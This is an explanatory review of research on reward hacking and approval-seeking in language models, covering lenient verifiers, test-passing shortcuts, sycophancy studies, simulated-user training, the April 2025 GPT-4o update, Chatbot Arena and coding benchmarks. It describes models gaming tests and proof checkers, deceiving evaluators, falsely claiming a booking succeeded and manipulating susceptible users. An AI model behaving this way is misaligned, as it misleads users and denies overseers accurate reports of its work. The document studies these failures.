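A program can calculate a reward exactly and still measure the wrong thing. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) ran a small experiment with a deliberately bad reward. They rewarded a model with 8 billion parameters for citations, legal jargon and length when it answered yes-or-no legal questions. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7%. The model answered only 11% of the questions in the required form, down from 90%, but got about two-thirds of those right. Its responses had grown until they reached the length limit, which cut off the last line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid giving a definite answer.

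Programs that check the result itself, called verifiers, look much safer, and flattery has no effect on them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a verifier compares the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, runs tests on code, or checks a formal proof. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits this method with the recent progress of reasoning models.

Verifiers still make errors, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) argues that accepting wrong answers is more dangerous than rejecting right ones. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 0.1% of the time, and 1% of the time gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Right answers and accepted wrong answers earn a reward of 1, and everything else earns 0. KL-penalised training multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded answers by the same factor, so the accepted wrong answers remain ten times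 as common as the right ones. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the verifier accepts 99.6% of the trained model's answers, but only 9% of its answers are right. If the verifier instead rejected half of the possible right answers and accepted no wrong ones, the same training would make the model right 92% of the time.

The model doesn't need to know how the verifier works, since training reinforces accidental successes too.

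*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tested this with tasks in which a program could check both a decision and the reasons for it. The researchers built seven verifiers, each with a fault at a different stage. Training on one lenient verifier produced less true reward than training on the exact reward in every repetition, and a second lenient verifier did more damage. When the verifier checked only the decision, almost every answer soon earned full reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

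Some verifiers are language models. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), one fine-tuned to check maths answers worked for about 450 rounds of training, after which its scores diverged sharply from those of GPT-4o, which the researchers used as the reference. The policy had learned to produce meaningless text that the verifier accepted. A verifier based on fixed rules remained stable.

Fixed rules are not always reliable either. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that reliability varied by 41 percentage points across widely used maths verifiers, mostly because of how they handled whitespace rather than mathematics. At least one verifier accepted some wrong answers, depending on the size of the number.

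### What a passed test leaves out

Code can pass every test without meeting the requirements of the task. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write kernels, which are specialised programs for graphics processors. Some produced the correct output and passed the tests by calling ready-made library functions instead of writing the kernels themselves.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) finds the same weakness in training for software repair, where tests check only the final code. An agent can pass by tailoring its code to the tests it can see, interfering with the tests, or looking up the fix that the original programmers published. Better tests would catch the first method, and protecting the test files would prevent the second. Neither would catch a copied fix, because it is correct. A user who only wants working software may not mind, but a developer who wants the model to learn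 debugging has rewarded the wrong skill. The paper therefore adds a system that monitors how the agent works.

Formal proofs leave less room for such shortcuts because software checks every step. But *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report that the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B exploited a flaw in a version of Lean, a widely used proof checker. The paper recommends auditing finished proofs with Lean's kernel, the small core program that does the final check. The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

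For most other tasks, a correct final answer is weak evidence of sound reasoning. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a reward for the final answer is the same for a valid derivation as for a guess with an invented explanation. Better results after such training also don't prove that the verifier caused them. Mahmoud and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved substantially with spurious rewards.

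Basing a reward on a checkable result, such as whether a program passes its tests, is still an improvement over basing it on human approval. It removes the incentive to please a judge, and when someone finds a fault in a test, people can usually agree that it is a fault and fix it. But the reward reflects only what the tests cover, and they don't measure whether the program was worth writing. Nobody has a comparable test for good advice.

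### Whether learned cheating spreads

Exploiting tests would be more dangerous if it also taught a model to misbehave elsewhere, and Wang and colleagues argue that it can. In their view, a model that keeps finding shortcuts may learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and then deceive evaluators or hide its intentions. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) also links reward hacking to broader misalignment.

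An experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives more limited support. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking in coding tasks. On their main measure of misaligned behaviour, the fine-tuned model scored 0%, the same as a comparison model that had not learned to hack. But an internal feature that the researchers associate with a toxic persona became more active on the same questions, which they regard as a possible early warning. GPT-4o learned from examples that already contained the hacks, so the experiment can't show whether a model that discovers hacks itself, through the rewards it receives, would generalise in the same way.

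## Experiments with human and simulated judges

In the gold-model experiments, the trained model's answers could not alter the standard of quality. Human judges are less stable because the answers they rate can affect them. An answer can mislead judges into approving of something that fails by their own standards, such as a program with a hidden bug. It can also change those standards, so that judges approve of something they would previously have rejected. Learning the facts leads judges to withdraw their approval in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

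More time and better information help a judge recognise misleading answers. They help much less once an answer has changed the judge's mind, because he may give the same high rating however long he thinks. To detect the change, researchers need his opinion from before he read the answer, or the opinion of someone outside the conversation.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied both human raters and a reward model. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful of two answers. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose.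 But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and more truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen.

They then tested how well judges resist persuasive falsehoods. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write replies that endorsed them, keeping the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained on both human and AI judgements, scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually gave a higher score to a correction that also explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the false reply higher 45% of the time. Bare corrections may have scored poorly partly because they contained so little.

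Human crowd-workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and could be misled about the facts, but they did not hold the misconceptions and so had no reason to feel flattered. A user who believes the misconception might well be a worse judge.

Optimising for the reward model's score had mixed effects. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion, or to go along with a user who had credited a poem to the wrong poet. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the assistant became more likely to accept a wrong attribution and to adjust its feedback to the user's tastes. Both outcomes are consistent with the covariance result, because the effect depends on which answers a particular model produces and how they score.

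Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so reinforcement learning cannot be the only cause. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did. That further training includes imitating example answers as well as optimising for preferences, so the finding does not isolate approval as the cause.

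### Evaluators who accept more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to spot. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a model wrote code to solve a problem. Both models had 7 billion parameters.

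The researchers used automatic rewards in place of human judgements during training. For the reading task, they used two reward models in turn, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general user preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For the programming task, a program passed if it succeeded on the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

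People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per answer. They could consult the passage, but reading all of its roughly 5,000 tokens would take about 15 minutes. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Judges earned more money for correct judgements.

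| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training, so they were not trying less hard. Most evaluators got worse, so the result is not due to a few gullible people.

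After training, the reading model's invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often. The programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators found this code hard to follow and tested it instead, but some wrong programs passed every test they wrote. Although these evaluators were misled, none of them came to prefer broken programs, and seeing the full set of tests would have corrected them.

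*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, seriously challenges the reading results. They examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the passage's opening, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. The model could therefore rarely learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Training could reward almost nothing except arguments that sounded good.

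Chandna and colleagues reran the version of the experiment that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%. When they cut the passage again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original paper's first author told them that the text had been cut deliberately, since human judges in an earlier study had not seen whole passages either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges could check arguments against other sources of information.

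This makes the reading experiments poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The evaluators' mistakes still show that a model rewarded mainly for sounding right can fool experienced readers. Chandna and colleagues reran neither the human evaluation nor the programming experiment. The programming result seems less affected by truncation, because only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. But the model's programs had a strict length limit, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to check.

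### Users who change their minds

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that an answer can change the person judging it. It reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged their side to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that did one or the other.

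The table gives the estimated effect of the endorsing replies, compared with the critical ones, in points on a seven-point scale.

| What participants reported | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
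| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the endorsing adviser's competence and integrity more. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism. A warmer or more neutral tone made no significant difference to their judgement of the dispute. Participants trusted a reply less when told it came from an AI, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

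A company that trained its assistant on these ratings would reinforce the endorsing replies. The ratings would also come from people who had just become more confident that they were right, and who would therefore see an adviser who agreed with them as perceptive. Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair". The answer helps to form the opinion that the user then judges it by, as it did with Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist.

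The experiments do not prove that the change of mind caused the higher ratings. People may enjoy agreement and rate the endorsing reply higher even if it did not change their opinion of the dispute. To separate the two explanations, some participants could be asked to rate the reply only after hearing the other side. If their ratings dropped along with their confidence, the change of mind probably caused part of the effect.

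It is also hard to tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often read supposedly neutral replies as mild approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right, so some participants may have had good reason to become more confident. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement because they came with an outside verdict, though this was only the majority view on an internet forum. All three experiments measured the effect of a single interaction.

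Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. The endorsing chatbot in the live experiment was about as agreeable as leading commercial systems.

### Training on simulated users

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on their users' ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, but the users were simulated by language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, who gave its replies a thumbs up or down, and the researchers trained it on the clearest successes and failures.

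They built four kinds of conversation in which a bad reply could earn a good rating.

| Conversation | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the desire |
| Travel booking | News that the booking worked, when the system had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Having tried something harmful and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
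| Politics | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking case, the model misleads the user, who cannot see the error and would object if he could. In the advice conversations, the model influences what the user does before he gives his later ratings, which is closer to changing the judge. Williams and colleagues concede that this scenario is unrealistic because the simulated user always enjoys the harmful choice.

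In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. Each user came with a short description, and the susceptible users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

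A calculation shows why such a small group can be enough. Suppose that two users in a hundred approve only of encouragement and the other 98 approve only of honest advice. An assistant that treats everyone alike can get at most 98% approval, by being honest. An assistant that can tell the two groups apart can get 100%. The incentive to treat susceptible users differently therefore remains however few they are, although a smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from. To the developer, the change in behaviour would look like a two-point improvement in satisfaction.

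Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model when only 2% of users were susceptible. Their general prompts rarely contain the cues that trigger the harmful replies. Paid raters are harder to target this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

The researchers also let the trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. In this reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, often while planning to manipulate him. That could mean the model had learned to deceive on purpose, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at its answer.

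### Simulated customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used simulated audiences to study competition. Two small open models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Each model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 copies of GPT-4o-mini, each playing a different character, voted for the one they preferred. The model then trained on the winner. In one variant, it also learned to predict what the characters said about both versions.

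The following results are for that variant. A win rate above 50% means that the trained model beat its original version. GPT-4o classified each message as deceptive or not.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
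| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary makes the trade-off between gains and harms look steeper than the table does. For example, it reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These figures come from the table's fifth row, where the increase is large relative to a very low starting rate. For sales and elections, the summary also combines gains and harms from different training runs. The Llama model's posts became both more popular and less deceptive, so winning an audience does not always require more deception.

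El and Zou evaluated about a thousand messages per task, so the first row represents a rise from roughly 9 deceptive sales pitches to 13. They averaged three runs of the GPT-4o grader, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary if they repeated the training. The increases in most rows are still notable because the models had instructions to stay truthful. Results were similar with a second simulated audience, defined by age, income and other demographic details, so it is less likely that the findings depended on the particular characters in the first.

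### Remedies and what they cost

Replies are much more often truthful when the judge puts more weight on truth. Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to be sycophantic, then had a judge select the best of 4,096 replies to each misconception. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies selected by the Claude 2 reward model were still sycophantic. With an ideal judge that always prefers a truthful reply, the figure was about 25%, presumably because the model had never produced a truthful reply in those cases. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead of their proxies, the models became more accurate and their mistakes misled evaluators far less often. But training on correctness requires correct answers, which developers don't have for most of the questions on which they need human judgement.

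Williams and colleagues tried two simpler remedies. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. They improved the model's scores on the standard tests, however, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was getting better.

The other approach was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but it discarded a large share of the data. Where it failed, the model had learned from borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to suggest that the trip was a bad idea, which is harder to recognise as manipulation.

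Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at identifying bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than chance on their programs, whose errors nobody had planted.

MONA, a method Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead changes what training can reward. It optimises one step at a time and scores each step by how useful an overseer expects it to be. In the advice conversations, ordinary training can reward the model for hiding a risk, because the user later enjoys the risky choice and gives a good rating. Under MONA, that later rating could not affect the earlier message's score, and the message would score well only if the overseer judged it a good idea in advance.

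This removes the reward for gradually changing a judge, but only if the overseer is not the person being influenced. It would not help in the therapy conversations if the user's immediate thumbs up remained the reward, since those conversations last a single turn. The drawback is that the system can learn only strategies whose value the overseer can foresee. If a few tedious questions at the start led to much better advice later, a system could discover this by trial and error in ordinary training, but MONA would discourage the questions unless the overseer recognised their value. This drawback should therefore be greatest on long tasks in which the system is more capable than its overseer.

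Human judges can also get help, such as AI-written criticism, extra test cases or a debate between two models. Wen and colleagues point out that most studies of such help have not tested it on subtly misleading errors, the kind that matters here. Another option is to wait before asking for a rating. A traveller who discovers at the airport that he has no booking will rate the assistant very differently, so delay should help against misleading answers whose consequences soon become obvious. It would help less with someone who has wrongly decided that he owes nobody an apology, because he may never find out. Delay also slows training, and some users will never come back to give a rating.

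### How far simulated judges can replace people

*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive the answers, although flattery only makes sense in relation to a person. Simulated judges do not fill this gap. Williams and colleagues told their simulated users how to react, so their experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are. El and Zou note that real audiences know things from outside the conversation and can punish a false claim, which could make deception less rewarding.

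The best evidence for simulating human judges comes from Wen and colleagues' programming task. Their reward for passing two easy tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one human and another. After training on this reward, the model also fooled real people. But a correlation measured on ordinary answers may not hold after optimisation, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison with people after training.

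Simulation is least convincing for studying how judges change. A language model playing a user can report a new opinion when its instructions or the conversation call for one, but it has no friendship to repair and no life outside the conversation in which to keep that opinion. Williams and colleagues considered experiments with real users too costly and possibly unethical, since the researchers would have had to expose people to potentially harmful advice.

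A long-run experiment with real users could avoid the most dangerous topics and still answer the main question. Researchers would randomly assign consenting users to an assistant retrained on its users' ratings, one retrained on the judgements of people outside the conversations, or one never retrained. All users would answer the same questions about their own disputes and decisions before the first conversation and at intervals over several months. Ratings alone would not be enough, because they would rise whether the advice had improved or the users had changed.

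At the end, the researchers would show users what the assistant had left out and ask them to rate its advice again. Lower ratings would indicate that it had misled them. If ratings stayed high but users' opinions had moved further than in the group whose assistant never changed, the assistant had probably changed their opinions. The researchers would still need an outside standard, such as a verdict from people who had heard both sides, to judge whether the change was for the better.

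The experiment would also have to be large. If 2% of users are susceptible, Cheng and colleagues' live chat study would have included about 16 of them. If the retrained assistant gave harmful advice to 30% of susceptible users and the unchanged one to 10%, the experiment would need about 62 susceptible people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference at a 5% significance level. That means recruiting about 3,100 users per group. Researchers would also need a way to identify susceptible users that doesn't depend on how the assistant treats them, such as a questionnaire given beforehand, and a rule for stopping early if those users came to harm.

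## Deployed AI systems optimised for approval, engagement and scores

Companies already train AI systems on the reactions of millions of users, a far larger trial than any researcher could run. But they publish few details, so the public evidence is mainly the companies' own accounts of failures, audits by outsiders with limited access, and test scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

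OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI was less certain about the cause in the fuller account it published on 2 May. It trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

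A small shift in the weights can be enough to favour flattery, as an invented example shows. Suppose the main signal scores a correction one point above a flattering answer, while user ratings score the flattering answer three points above the correction. Lowering the main signal's weight from 80% to 70%, with user ratings making up the rest, turns a 0.2-point lead for the correction into a 0.2-point lead for the flattering answer. If the base policy flatters 30% of the time and the optimisation pressure is 5, the formula for KL-penalised training gives 14% flattery at the 80% weight and 54% at the 70% weight.

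The update went through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, and high-stakes topics such as suicide | Did not block the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage | Users seemed to like the model |
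| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in use | Some testers said that it "felt" slightly off |

The trial with users was a weak check because it measured the same kind of approval as the new reward signal. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well in such a trial, whether or not its advice has improved. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval, but none of those used to approve releases tested for sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process. The only remaining check was the testers, some of whom were more worried about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

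It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the user trial looked good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, an approach with the same limits as waiting before asking for a rating.

The episode is good evidence that sycophancy can get past a leading developer's checks and reach a very large number of people. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs-up signal, because several things changed at once. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. Retraining the model with one change removed at a time would have helped separate the causes, but neither account reports doing this. Neither account gives figures for how often the old and new versions flattered people, so outsiders cannot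 tell how large the change was. The problem was probably wider than one update, because the models that Cheng and colleagues tested often sided with the user.

### What Twitter users read and what they said they wanted

Social media companies usually use a less direct proxy than ratings. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, share it or linger on it for at least two minutes. This treats attention as evidence of what people want, although people also stop to look at things that annoy them.

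Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. They published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, then recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each person, hiding them while it did so. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

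The table shows how the tweets chosen by the algorithm differed from the latest tweets. The unit is the standard deviation among the latest tweets, so 0.5 means a shift of half the typical spread.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
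| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader's wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site than a chronological timeline did. Yet users valued the tweets it selected only slightly more overall, and valued the political ones less. A company that looked only at the average for all tweets would see a small improvement and miss the decline for political tweets.

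These results show a gap between engagement and stated preferences, but not how the gap changes with optimisation pressure, because Milli and colleagues compared only two timelines at one point in time. The comparison may also understate the algorithm's influence, because over the years the algorithm can affect whom people follow and what others write, and both affect the chronological timeline. On the other hand, the feelings people reported straight after reading may not last. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram in which changing the ranking did not significantly affect hostility between political camps over up to three months. Their own participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

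Milli and colleagues simulated an apparent remedy, ranking by stated preference. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This selection was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Ties were common because people could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent". When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the problem largely disappeared, and readers did not see more from their own side.

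This simulation is a limited test because a real platform could choose from thousands of tweets, including civil ones from political opponents, which the sample lacked. Agan and colleagues, whom the audit cites, found that ranking by stated preference on Facebook showed people less of their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. The effect may therefore depend on which groups are involved. Stated preferences are also ambiguous, as when a smoker tells his doctor he wants to quit.

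### Votes on Chatbot Arena

AI companies compete directly for approval on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a public ranking, which journalists and companies follow closely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million of these contests and argued that large companies could distort the ranking.

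They mainly objected that companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google over three months. Picking the highest of many scores is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. The winner scores highest partly by luck and partly because voters like it more, and these two causes need different remedies.

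To measure how much luck affects scores, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena's operators replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes only its highest score benefits from this noise. The intervals extended about 21 points either way. If they were 95% intervals and 27 identical models had been submitted, the highest score would on average have been about 21 points too high. Arena's own estimate is lower, at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible because more votes reduce the noise.

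The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* produces larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. Arena also points out that their size depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary.

As Arena says, new votes after release gradually remove the effect of luck, but they do not remove a real difference in popularity. Arena considers this a benefit because testing helps companies find their best models, which is true if voters prefer better answers. But if two versions are equally accurate and one is more charming, the company will release the charming one, and further votes will confirm its lead.

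Meta's Llama 4 entry on Arena shows that this concern is realistic. Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made clearer that it had entered a version customised "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly downloadable version as a separate entry.

Companies can also train on prompts from the site. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, which uses 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena and has another AI model judge the answers. As the share of Arena data rose from zero to 30% and then 70%, the model's win rate against a version of Llama rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, went from 66.5% to 64.4% and then 65.9%.

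Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, but a flat MMLU score is weak evidence, because practice at open-ended conversation might make a model more useful without improving its exam results. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses no human votes. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. A better test would have been to enter the three models on the site and have experts check their answers.

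The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Arena says its rules have been public since March 2024 and apply to everyone, and that it tested nine unreleased models for the AI company Cohere. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew of the option. Eight of the paper's 13 authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and Arena has a reputation to protect.

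The apparent dispute between Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* over open models' share of the site is mostly about what counts as open. Arena objects to a figure of 8.8% and gives 40.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models that are free to download but not fully open source, for a total of 38.6%.

A policy that Arena's operators, LMArena, updated in September 2025 lets every company test several versions privately. If a company releases one of them, that version's score stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive, which deals with the luck in the private tests. Singh and colleagues had also asked the operators to publish every score permanently, but the policy still allows companies to withdraw private models and keep their results private. Willison had earlier criticised Arena's first response for ignoring this request, and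 argued that the hidden scores would help people judge how good companies are at building useful models.

### Two coding benchmarks

Scores on coding benchmarks can become misleading even though they do not depend on anyone's approval. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to repair the code, which a program then checks with hidden tests. OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an earlier version.

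OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, a correct fix would fail unless it included a function called "get_annotation". Other tests checked whether additional bugs had been fixed.

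That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If these can't be passed without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Models did have some inside knowledge, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 mentioned a setting that the tests required but the problem description left out, and correctly named the version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI also used another model to test what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce from the benchmark. In some cases, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem.

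The benchmark's problems and solutions were on public websites that developers use for training data, so models could have been trained on the answers without anyone intending to cheat. This differs from the Chicago case, where teachers altered answer sheets. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

It withdrew that recommendation later in 2026. In eight months, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of these broken (27% of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34%). The true share could be higher if the filter missed some broken tasks.

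Even if the best model passed every sound task, it must also have passed broken ones amounting to 8% to 14% of the benchmark. Some of these had tests so lax that incomplete repairs could pass. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the solution. Lax tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, so it is hard to tell whether 80.3% overstates or understates the model's skill. The earlier audit was less likely to find lax tests because it covered only problems that a model often failed.

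OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use because its models compete on them. But it published examples from the first audit that others can check against the public code, and withdrawing its own recommendation was presumably embarrassing.

### A model that cheats during the measurement

Cheating by the model being tested is harder to correct for. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete (METR, 2026). It usually measures this by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

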